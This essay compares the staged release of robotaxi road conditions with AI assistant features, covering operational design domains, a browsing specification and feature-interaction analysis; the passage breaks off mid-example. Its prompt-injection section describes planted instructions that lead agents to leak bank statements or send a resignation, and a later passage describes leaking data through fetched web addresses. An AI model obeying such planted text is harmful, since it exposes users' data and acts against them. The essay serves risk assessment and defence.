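# Staging the Release of AI Features Compared with Adding Road Conditions to a Robotaxi Service

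## Road conditions and AI features as steps of a staged release

Staged release means bringing a product into use part by part, so that its maker can learn from a small exposure before taking on a larger one. Robotaxi companies, which run taxi services without human drivers, expand across places and driving conditions, starting with a few districts of a city, then adding the rest of it, then night, rain, airports and freeways. Companies that build AI assistants also release in stages, adding named features such as voice, memory, web browsing, computer use and code execution. Robotaxi companies and regulators already have a working practice for naming, approving, excluding and restoring road conditions. How well that practice would work for AI depends on whether a feature is the same kind of step as a road condition, where a step is whatever a company or regulator adds, approves or withdraws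 at one time.

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying paying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), the company first offered the rides to "a growing number of public riders" and planned to add Austin, Atlanta and other cities later. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* reports that employees and their guests had already ridden on freeways for more than a year, and that a product manager said the company would expand the service gradually. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) lists the next additions as freeways in more cities, more airports, and groundwork for over 20 further cities, including Tokyo and London.

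OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, its AI assistant, in a similar way. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small portion of users in February 2024, and in September the company opened the feature to its Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. Both companies widened the group of people who had the addition. Releasing an addition in stages limits how many people a fault can reach, whether in a car or a chatbot, but it doesn't settle what the addition does to the system itself.

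### Automated driving systems and their domains

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition comes from J3016, the taxonomy of SAE International, an association of engineers, and appears unchanged in a joint text by ISO and SAE International (2021), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In this definition, driving consists of six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings; responding to what appears in them; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing a destination or deciding whether to travel.

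Waymo's system is at Level 4 on SAE's scale from 0 to 5, which means that it can drive without a person ready to take over, but only under certain conditions. These conditions are called its operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), by Nick Webb, Daniel Smith and colleagues at Waymo, quotes SAE's J3016 standard, which defines the domain as the conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road.

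The dimensions of a domain are usually place, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A domain may, for example, limit place to a mapped district of one city, road type to freeways, speed to 25 mph, weather to dry conditions or rain below 2.5 mm an hour, or time of day to daylight. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for describing such domains, groups the details into scenery (fixed features such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The limit on one dimension can depend on another. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

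When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain or something breaks during a trip, a Level 4 system must be able to bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Depending on the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or drive back to a depot. On a fast freeway, it may have to leave the moving lanes before stopping.

The approved domain, meaning the conditions a regulator allows, can be larger than the served domain, the conditions in which the company runs its service on a given day. A company with a permit for an airport does not have to send cars there. In the European Union the approved domain includes weather limits, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, whereas in Denver Waymo decides whether to drive in snow and had not announced a decision when it opened there. Readiness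 decisions inside the company are narrower still. Webb and colleagues describe each one as applying to a specific configuration of the system for a specific deployment. A configuration, for cars or for AI, is the exact set of conditions or features that are on together.

### Five AI features

The driving standards also use the word "feature", for a function that works at a given level of automation within a particular domain, so the definition of a driving feature includes its conditions. An AI feature is defined more loosely, as a named ability that a company adds to an AI model in a product. Customers can tell roughly from the name what the assistant can now do, but the name doesn't specify where or for what purpose people will use it.

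Voice lets a user talk to the assistant and hear it answer. The microphone can also pick up other people in the room, and depending on the product, the system may keep a recording or transcript. Voice alone does not let the assistant act outside the conversation.

Memory lets an AI assistant store details from a user's conversations and use them to shape its answers in later ones. OpenAI's examples include a preferred format for meeting notes and a child's love of jellyfish.

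With browsing, the assistant fetches web pages and uses them in its reply. Most of what it reads comes from strangers, and it may store little beyond the conversation. Browsing gives it the ability to send requests to other people's servers.

Computer use goes further, since the assistant operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, or a web browser, much as a person would. It can read whatever the screen shows and do whatever the user's accounts permit, from filling in a form to buying a plane ticket, and it leaves sent messages, orders and changed settings in those accounts. OpenAI advises users to watch its agent when it works on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and compares this to keeping their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

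Code execution lets the assistant write and run programs. These programs can read files they have access to, save new ones, and carry out calculations or changes that the model could otherwise only describe in text. Developers commonly run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a harmful program away from the rest of the machine.

Companies combine several of these abilities in an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. If someone asks how to decline a meeting, a chatbot gives advice, but an agent with access to their calendar may decline the meeting for them.

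An AI agent that reads outside material is open to prompt injection, in which it mistakes text in a web page, file or message for instructions from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an apartment listing with planted instructions that lead the assistant to recommend that apartment whatever the user asked for. In a more serious example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of them gets it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI has produced a similar failure in its own tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an automated attacker planted an email in an inbox, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive when it should have drafted an out-of-office reply. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant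 scale, but it expected them to try, and it regards the problem as a long-term one.

### Conditions and abilities

Adding a road condition changes a robotaxi's surroundings but not its task, while adding an AI feature changes what the system can do. The six driving subtasks are the same on a freeway as on a residential street. Speeds are higher and errors do more harm, but the vehicle still only steers, accelerates, brakes and signals. An AI assistant with memory, by contrast, can use something a user mentioned in March to answer a question in June, and one with computer use can spend the user's money.

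This difference affects how reviewers judge risk. For a robotaxi, a reviewer can keep one list of the ways a vehicle may move wrongly or fail to move, and ask how likely each becomes on a freeway, at night or in snow. Each condition brings new hazards, but they all result in the vehicle being somewhere it should not be. For an AI assistant, each new feature makes the list longer. How much longer depends on what the assistant could already access. An agent that can send email, for example, poses a different risk once it can also open bank statements.

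The distinction between putting a system in new surroundings and giving it new things to do is a matter of degree. A new road condition may call for a new skill, such as crossing several fast lanes to reach a shoulder, and Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving without a human backup is easy to learn and very hard to master. Among AI features, voice is fairly close to a road condition, because it mostly puts an existing conversation into a new medium. Browsing is a mixture, since it places the model in new surroundings, full of text that strangers wrote, and also gives it something new to do. Computer use is at the far end from voice. The distinction still holds, because even a hard road condition leaves the vehicle with the same few controls.

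### Four tests of a clean step

Staging works best when a planner can treat each step as a separate decision. For that, people must be able to describe the step precisely, and the company must be able to exclude it and restore it on its own. Evidence from earlier steps must also carry over to it, and adding it must not change the risk of what is already running.

A step's description is precise if an outsider could tell at any moment whether the system is inside that step. ISO asks for objective boundaries, such as a rainfall figure. A city's name works less well because, under ISO's format, a zone includes everything inside it unless the definition excludes it. "Denver" would therefore include snow, about 56 inches a year by TNW's figure, compared with under five in Nashville, Waymo's coldest city before Denver.

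Memory is harder to define because the name has covered several systems. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes the 2024 version as relying heavily on explicit requests to remember something, though according to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT could also pick up details unasked. From April 2025 the feature drew on all of a user's past conversations. The 2026 version builds on a background process called "dreaming", which selects useful information from the chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. By OpenAI's own measurements, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. An approval of "memory" given in 2024 would not describe what users have now.

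A robotaxi service can drop one road condition and keep the others, because a route planner can avoid freeways. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it withdrew freeway rides in every market but kept its city streets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. Users can turn off ChatGPT's memory at any time, and while it is off ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories. However, deleting a chat leaves the memories that came from it in place until the user deletes those too, so a company that wanted to undo the release of memory, and not just pause it, would have to deal with what the feature had already collected. A car that goes back to city streets has no equivalent store of passengers' details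 to clear.

Evidence from one road condition partly applies to another. The same system, with the same sensors, has to recognise a motorcycle on a freeway and on a side street, so city miles provide some of the evidence needed for freeways, but not all of it. Waymo's practice is consistent with this. At each new location or condition, the company starts with manual driving, moves to automated driving with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only after a separate decision. It based its freeway launch on millions of miles on freeways. For AI features, the earlier record can lack any evidence about the failure that matters. A million harmless conversations in which the model saw only its user's words contain no trial of prompt injection, so they show very little about how the model will behave once it reads strangers' web pages.

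The last requirement is that existing uses stay as safe as they were. A passenger who rides only on local streets should face the same risk after Waymo adds freeways, provided that the new condition does not occur on the old trips and that changes to the shared software do not make street driving worse. Both points need checking, and rain would fail the first because it falls on streets and freeways alike. New AI features, however, are often designed to change existing ones. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations* reported that the 2025 memory upgrade worked across all of ChatGPT's modalities, and AiNews' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations* names text, voice and images. A reviewer who tested voice before the upgrade would have tested a version that could not yet draw on all of a user's past conversations.

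## Describing a step precisely enough to approve it

Before Waymo can carry paying passengers in California, it must provide a public, written description of the conditions in which its cars will drive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves these conditions, called the operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission then approves a passenger safety plan for them. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the latest such approval, on 14 August 2026, for a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

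### What California approved

The description fills two pages of Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*. A footnote quotes the legal definition from section 227.02(j) of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations. That definition is close to SAE's and doesn't set how much detail a company must give about any condition. Most of the six rows in Waymo's statement are very broad.

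The roadway type row covers every road and area that a taxi or delivery vehicle can reach, including freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. The speed range row covers all speed limits, and the time of day row covers all hours. Only the weather row has an exclusion. Waymo accepts all rain, fog and "other conditions", but for now it will not run cars without a driver when widespread snow or ice has built up on the road. It adds that its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, but gives no speeds. It also doesn't define "widespread", so an engineer would have to ask Waymo whether three icy side streets count.

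The fifth row covers dynamic operating parameters, which are limits Waymo can change at various times for some or all of its cars, for instance by restricting certain hours, road features or weather. The last row is a map, where Waymo writes that its system transfers well to new places, though it still validates each one first.

Between March and November 2025, only the map changed. The DMV approved the other five rows on 17 March 2025, and Waymo kept them unchanged when the agency approved a wider area on 21 November. Before the November approval, the company could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose, and mainly within the city limits in Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. After the Commission's decision in August 2026, the permitted area covered 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to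 offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). California's regulators have therefore recently been approving places in stages, but they accepted the roads, speeds, hours and weather together.

Waymo stages conditions itself, in the domain it serves, and that domain can lag far behind the approved one, as it did with freeways. The Commission cleared paid freeway rides around San Francisco and Los Angeles at the start of March 2024, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). At the time, Waymo had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver. In January 2025 it let its cars onto Los Angeles freeways with only its own employees as passengers, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The domain that the DMV approved that March included freeways. Members of the public first rode on them in November, about twenty months after the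 Commission's approval, and Waymo chose the timing of every step in between.

Waymo has announced that it will also expand gradually in the new counties. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) mentions one reason unrelated to driving: the company first has to set up depots and charging facilities.

An approval this broad sets an outer limit but gives a reviewer little help in judging any single step. The approved domain already included freeways, where Waymo later withdrew service after its cars had trouble there. Someone who wants to know what the public is exposed to this week needs the served domain, with its dates and reasons, which the statement doesn't include.

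### Writing conditions so that software can check them

Waymo's rows come close to what engineers call a permissive definition, which includes everything the text does not exclude. A restrictive definition includes only what the text lists. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference and uses the restrictive kind. The choice matters most for conditions nobody thought of. On a plain reading of Waymo's weather row, a flooded street is inside the domain, because water is neither snow nor ice. Under a restrictive definition, it would stay outside until someone added flooding to the list.

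A restrictive definition needs a long list of things to specify, and ISO 34503, the ISO standard for describing domains, supplies one. It breaks each broad condition into attributes, and those into finer ones. "Road" becomes a drivable area with a lane specification, which covers lane dimensions, markings, type, direction of travel and speed limit. Markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and a lane may be for ordinary traffic, buses, trams, cyclists or emergencies. A reviewer can then approve ordinary traffic lanes with clear markings, rather than all "city streets", and ask separately about lanes with blurred markings.

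Skoglund and colleagues translated these attributes into Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template gives each attribute a type and, where appropriate, a permitted range and a default value. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Direction of travel has no default, so the user must choose left or right. In their example for Sweden, the speed limit is 15 and the maximum for the whole file is 30, so a value of 45 would break the template's rule before anyone drove a test. A testing program can use the finished file directly, and people can also read it as a diagram.

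Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, goes a step further and turns a domain into statements that are true or false. He starts from a plain sentence: the system may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, up to a speed of 60 km/h. This becomes

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

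Each attribute has a value at a given time and place, so software can check whether each statement is true. The vehicle is inside its domain only while all three hold. Writing the limits this way also exposes small ambiguities. "Up to 60" could include a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h, but the formula excludes it.

Shakeri thinks the ISO standard classifies the wrong thing. Its attributes describe the world any vehicle drives in, but a design domain belongs to one system and, in his view, changes whenever the sensors or the design change. A company can therefore use the standard's vocabulary but still has to show which values its own vehicle can handle. Waymo's statement applies the same rows to two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, so a reviewer who agreed with Shakeri would ask for evidence on each.

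Test results can be misleading even when the list of conditions is exact, because the list doesn't include how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. In Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the system would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers covered the whole domain, but neither measured the accuracy a customer would experience. A robotaxi company would have the same problem if it chose its mix of test conditions for convenience and then quoted one failure rate for "all weather".

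### Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposes that AI developers should borrow the concept. She objects to the usual way of auditing general models such as GPT-3, which is to measure general properties without specifying where the model will be used. There are then so many possible applications, and so many possible harms, that she calls the assessment "intractable".

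She draws a comparison with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and has no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every environment. She concludes that assessors should assess the risks of each intended use, and that they can do useful work without first solving how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks.

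To describe a use, Khlaaf proposes five categories:

- *Application or domain*, such as health, law or finance.
- *Users and agents*, which covers the people who use the system, the people whose data it contains or judges, the workers who label its training data, and anyone who supervises it.
- *Vector*, the part of the system through which harm could arise, from training data to source code to the interface.
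- *Protected characteristics*, such as race, age or disability.
- *Assets*, such as data, computing power and money.

The categories become the columns of a hazard table. Each row starts with a hazard and the event that triggers it, and the assessor fills in a value for every category, even those that seem irrelevant. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the entries are human health, end user, training data, race and data. The effect is a greater chance that the classifier misses a cancer. The assessor grades each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E. Khlaaf grades this one 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor grades the hazard again after each safeguard and continues until no undesirable risk remains.

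The grades are the weak part, as Khlaaf acknowledges. An engineer can often measure how frequently a mechanical part breaks, but the design of a learning system determines how it learns, not what it learns. She leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future research. The categories are more useful because they make an assessor consider specific combinations of people, application and interface that a list of general harms would miss.

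Her list contains no product features. An assistant with browsing and one without could have the same application, users and assets, and the closest place to record the difference would be the interface entries under "vector". The list also has no category for what the system may do. That omission was reasonable in early 2023, when most systems returned text or images to a person who then decided what to do with them.

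### Adding actions to the domain

Later proposals for AI agents fill that gap. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) marks an intermediate stage, equating the domain with the permitted range of inputs. For example, a request for a cake recipe is outside the domain of a chatbot that troubleshoots internet connections. This definition works for a system that only answers, but it is not enough for one that acts, because the same harmless input may lead the system to draft an email or to send one.

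Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, put actions inside the domain. Their subject is software agents that defend computer networks, for example by cutting an infected machine off from the rest. They define the domain as a subset of all combinations of four things,

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A is the kind of asset, T the time window, D the sensitivity of the data and P the permitted response. A company might let the agent isolate a test machine during normal operation and forbid it to revoke passwords across the whole organisation. Because the domain is a set of combinations, a response can be inside it for one asset and outside it for another. In one scenario they work through, an agent mistakes an approved bulk transfer of files for ransomware and shuts down a service that customers use. The fault was partly in the specification, which had no entry for planned migrations. The scenario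 is a paper exercise, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, and not a measurement from a working security team.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, keep actions separate from the domain because agents can do far more kinds of things than a car. Their draft profile for a bank's agent has four parts: how much the agent does without a person, the domain (use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure), the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard each is to undo, from reading a record to moving funds, changing access permissions and creating further agents.

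The profile covers one deployment, including the exact model version, the tools, the credentials and the person responsible. A new use case, a more consequential class of action or the removal of a critical control would ordinarily void it, as would a model change that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that a stated limit works in practice. If a bank claims that a person approves every important action, but the logs show that people click "approve" without looking, the profile must classify the agent as working without that approval. Waymo's statement has no equivalent check, although the DMV may ask for evidence elsewhere.

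### A specification of "browsing"

Suppose a company wants to switch on "browsing" in an AI assistant so that its purchasing staff can compare suppliers' prices. The word has covered quite different abilities. OpenAI's first browsing tool for ChatGPT, released as a plugin in March 2023, could only fetch pages and could not submit forms. Operator, OpenAI's agent released in January 2025, clicked, typed and scrolled in its own browser, where users could log in to their accounts. In Atlas, the browser OpenAI released in October 2025, the agent could work on sites where the user was already logged in. An approval of "browsing" given in 2023 would no longer have held in late 2025, though the name had hardly changed.

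Even the oldest and narrowest version needs more than one line of description. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) puts read-only web access at its own level on a scale of what agents can do, below the ability to modify records. That distinction is sensible, but "read-only" doesn't describe what the assistant can reveal. To fetch a page, the assistant sends the page's address to someone else's server, and that address can contain text. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction could request a page from an attacker's site with the user's phone number in the address, without filling in a form. The specification therefore has to cover outgoing data separately from actions.

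A specification that the company's reviewer could approve might look like this. The values are invented for the example.

| Item | Approved | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Comparing published prices and delivery terms, for purchasing staff | Any other task or user |
| Sources read | Public pages on 40 named supplier sites | Search results, forums, links that lead off the list |
| Data sent out | Requests for addresses already in the approved index | Any address, form or search term that the model writes itself |
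| Accounts | None; each session starts without cookies or saved passwords | Any site where a user is logged in |
| Actions | Open a page, scroll, copy text into a draft comparison | Submit a form, place an order, send a message, run a download |
| Version | The named model, instructions and browser tool | Any other version until the company has retested it |
| Other features | None | Memory, code execution, email |

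A tester can check each row. For outgoing data, she plants an instruction on a test page telling the assistant to put the conversation into a web address, then reads the network log. For accounts, she looks for cookies. For actions, she should first check whether the browser tool has a "submit" function at all, because leaving a function out of the software is a firmer limit than instructing the model not to use it. In the terms of Hsu and colleagues, this agent may read, analyse and draft, but may not communicate with outsiders or spend money.

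The version row has no obvious counterpart among road conditions, but each of Waymo's readiness decisions also applies to one configuration of the system. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends that after an upgrade, the company not only confirm that the new model is as accurate as the old one but also repeat the tests at the boundaries between what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose and what it may never do. A better model might well compare prices more accurately and also find more inventive ways around a blocked link.

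Arora and colleagues also ask which sources an agent may trust, which take precedence, how long it keeps what it learns and when it must stop. The table could include a few more rows on those subjects, but eventually it would become too long for anyone to maintain. They suggest scaling the detail to the risk, so that a hospital's agent gets a full policy and a code review tool gets a short one. A reviewer will often have to write the specification without much help from the maker. In an index of 30 deployed agents that Arora and colleagues cite, 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

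### Does a general assistant have a domain?

The purchasing example is easy because the staff have one job. The main objection to borrowing the concept of a domain is that people use ChatGPT for homework, divorce letters and tax, and its makers cannot list the tasks in advance. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, such as one that handles airline reservations and cannot reach the internet, from general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for an open-ended set of tasks. The airline's agent has a natural domain, but an accurate entry for a general-purpose agent in the first row of the table would be "anything".

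Khlaaf answers that the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use, can still define a domain even if the developer can't. Singapore's guidance for companies follows the same order, judging by the contents of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, which put the choice of suitable use cases before the limits and permissions. A hospital, a bank and the purchasing department can each write a specification for the same model and reach different conclusions about what is safe. This also suggests approving applications instead of features.

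This reply is convincing for organisations that actually narrow the use, but weaker where the deployer offers something almost as general as the original product. Several large banks run platforms on which staff build their own agents, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. Hsu and colleagues concede that a single profile for such a platform "would be too broad to bind anything". They propose a ceiling instead. Without predicting what each agent will be for, the bank guarantees that no agent on the platform can exceed a stated level of independence without passing a stated check, use actions outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorised context. The software has to enforce these limits because a written policy would not be enough. A single counterexample disproves the bank's claim.

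A ceiling of this kind would also suit a consumer assistant. OpenAI cannot list its users' purposes, but it can state which sources the browsing tool reads, what it may send, whether it accesses accounts, which actions it takes and which model runs it. Leaving the purpose open is a real loss, because a ceiling shows that an agent is contained but, as Hsu and colleagues point out, not whether it does its work well. An assistant that never leaves its permitted sites can still misread a drug dosage on one of them.

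## Working out on paper which steps interact

The specification for the purchasing assistant excluded memory, code execution and email because of what browsing could do in combination with them. The description of browsing alone doesn't explain these exclusions, so a reviewer has to compare the features with one another to justify them. Much of that comparison can be done without a running system, using good descriptions and a list of outcomes to prevent. Telephone engineers were already doing this kind of work in the 1990s.

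### Call waiting and call forwarding

Telephone companies could offer features once computers controlled their exchanges, from the 1960s onwards. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as an increment of functionality and writes a system as

B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

where B is the base system and each F is a feature. If the formula were the whole story, every feature would be a clean step, which a company could add or remove without touching the rest. In practice, features affect one another. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) quotes a definition of a feature interaction as "some way in which a feature modifies or influences the behaviour of another feature". Some interactions are intended, as when memory shapes what a voice assistant says. Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021), in *Learning Feature Interactions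 With and Without Specifications*, describe the unwanted kind, in which each feature works as intended without the other, but a product with both does something its developers did not intend.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives call waiting and call forwarding as the standard example of a feature interaction. Suppose Ann subscribes to both, and Cara rings while Ann is talking to Ben. Call waiting should play a tone to Ann and keep Cara on the line, but call forwarding should send Cara to Ann's colleague because Ann's line is busy. The exchange can't do both with one call. Each feature passes its own tests and neither has a bug in the usual sense, but they specify different responses to the same event, a call to a busy line.

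Someone has to decide which feature takes precedence, and the rule can be complicated. In the exchange manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*, forwarding of all calls takes precedence over call waiting, but the result of forwarding on busy depends on the telephone. When the line is busy and another call is waiting, the exchange forwards calls to the attendant from an analogue telephone, but not from one of the maker's own telephones with a call waiting key.

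The order in which the exchange runs two features can matter too. If do-not-disturb runs before call logging, it blocks the call and the exchange never logs it. If logging runs first, both work. So a list of active features may not fully describe the configuration.

Zave (1995), in *Secrets of Call Forwarding*, wrote that call forwarding and related features had "remained mysterious" despite the efforts of many experts. Kästner and colleagues attributed the difficulty to scale, since different manufacturers and network providers ran features on connected equipment and no developer could foresee every interaction between those features.

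Engineers commonly looked for interactions by inspecting features two at a time, and they still do. For each pair, they ask whether the features respond to the same event, use the same resource or have conflicting goals, and whether one breaks an assumption the other relies on. Researchers held competitions in the 1990s to find interactions in written requirements. The method suits a release planner because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Twenty features have 190 pairs but over a million combinations.

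### Dependencies inside a car

Car software has the same problem. *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) analysed 94 features for driving dynamics and driver assistance in a planned BMW sports utility vehicle. The study broke the features down into 325 software components and counted a dependency whenever a component of one feature sent data to a component of another, which gave 1,451 dependencies. Of the 94 features, 81 depended on another one. Only nine had no connection to any other, and one influenced 53 others.

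Vogelsang and Fuhrmann then showed a sample of the dependencies to four BMW experts, each responsible for some of the features. The experts had not known about 58% of the sampled dependencies, but they could explain most of those once they saw the signals involved. An earlier study of a truck had found that at least 69% of 55 features were connected.

The BMW data are old (the newest work the study cites dates from 2012), and they come from one department of one company. A dependency here means that data pass between two features, which is often what the designers wanted, so the count does not measure faults. It also leaves out features that affect each other through the road, as when one brakes and another reacts to the change in speed.

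The study covers software functions, not road conditions, so it doesn't show that rain interacts with freeways. It does suggest how a software change made for freeways could alter driving on side streets, through a dependency that no engineer has in mind. With a map of the dependencies, the engineers would at least know which functions to test again.

When engineers find a conflict, they usually let one feature override the other. For example, Kästner and colleagues describe a rule that always picks the lowest speed when parts of a self-driving car call for different ones. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, point out that this works badly when both features matter. In their example, a drone is carrying an organ for transplant. A delivery feature requires it to reach the hospital in time, while a safety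 feature requires it to land when the battery falls below 10%. Chu and colleagues relax one or both requirements slightly, for instance by flying more slowly and landing at 8%. A robotaxi that stays in service during rain but drives more slowly is a similar compromise.

### Interactions that raise a risk

In a compounding interaction, two conditions together raise a risk by more than you would predict from their separate effects. There are two usual ways to make that prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi has one crash per million miles on dry days, two on rainy days and three on dry nights. Compared with a dry day, rain alone doubles the risk and night alone triples it.

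On the additive scale, the extra risks add up. Rain contributes one extra crash and night two, on top of the one that would happen anyway:

RR(rain and night) = RR(rain) + RR(night) − 1 = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4

On the multiplicative scale, each condition multiplies the risk by the same factor whatever else is going on:

RR(rain and night) = RR(rain) × RR(night) = 2 × 3 = 6

If the company observes a relative risk of 9 on rainy nights, the conditions interact on both scales. If it observes 5, they interact only on the additive scale, because 5 is more than the additive prediction of 4 but less than the multiplicative prediction of 6. In the second case, a company could truthfully tell a regulator that it had found no excess risk on rainy nights, without disclosing that it had used the multiplicative scale. The additive scale is usually better for decisions about public safety because it measures the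 number of extra crashes. Statistical models of crash rates often use the multiplicative scale, where "no interaction" means a relative risk of 6.

Simple physics can show where to expect compounding before anyone drives a test mile. A car's braking distance, leaving aside reaction time, is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 mph on a dry road with μ = 0.7, the distance is about 13 metres. Doubling the speed makes it 52 metres. If a wet road halves the grip, the distance at 30 mph is 26 metres. Adding the two increases gives a prediction of 65 metres for a wet freeway at 60 mph, but the formula gives 105. Braking distance isn't crash risk, because a careful driver slows down and leaves a longer gap. Even so, a planner who approved "rain" on city streets and "freeways" in dry weather would have good reason to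 treat wet freeways as a separate step.

A planner can do only part of this work on paper, because the size of a compounding interaction has to be measured, and that takes many miles. If the true rate on rainy nights were 6 crashes per million miles, a company that drove one million such miles would still have about a 15% chance of seeing nine or more. Over ten million miles, the difference between 60 and 90 crashes would be hard to mistake for chance. Miles on rainy nights on a particular freeway in a particular city accumulate slowly, which is one reason interactions between road conditions may be discovered only in service.

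### Interactions that make something possible

In an enabling interaction, two features together allow an action that neither allows alone. These interactions are common in ordinary software. Khoshmanesh and colleagues use the example of an email program with encryption and automatic forwarding. Ann sends Ben an encrypted message. Ben's program decrypts it and forwards it to Cara, but it doesn't have Cara's key, so it sends the message over the internet as plain text that anyone could read. The problem requires both features, because without forwarding the message would stay with Ben, and without encryption nobody would expect it to be secret.

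Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this idea into a formal method for AI systems. The method starts with a set of capabilities, drawn as points, or nodes. A capability is anything the system can do, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. The method then adds rules, each with one or more inputs and one or more outputs. A rule fires only when *all* its inputs are present. In Spera's example of an assistant that books a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, the flight search and the hotel search.

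The third element is the closure, which is everything the system can eventually do from a given starting point. To compute it, one starts with the capabilities that are switched on, fires every rule whose inputs are all there, adds the outputs, and repeats until nothing new appears. If A is the starting set, the rounds are

C₀ = A
Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the outputs of every rule whose inputs all lie in Cᵢ

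The process always ends, because rules only add capabilities and there is a limited number to add. The Paris assistant starts with two capabilities (understanding the request and reading the customer's profile) and has all twelve after five rounds.

Finally, someone lists the forbidden capabilities. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera proves that two safe sets can be unsafe together, using an example with three nodes, u₁, u₂ and f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. A system with only one of u₁ and u₂ is safe because it can't fire the rule, but a system with both reaches f. This could not happen if every rule had a single input, because anything the combined system reached would already be reachable from one of its parts.

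Applied to AI features, the nodes might be memory, browsing, private details, strangers' text, outgoing messages and a leak of private details to a stranger, which is forbidden. There are four rules:

- memory → private details
- browsing → strangers' text
- browsing → outgoing messages
- private details + strangers' text + outgoing messages → leak

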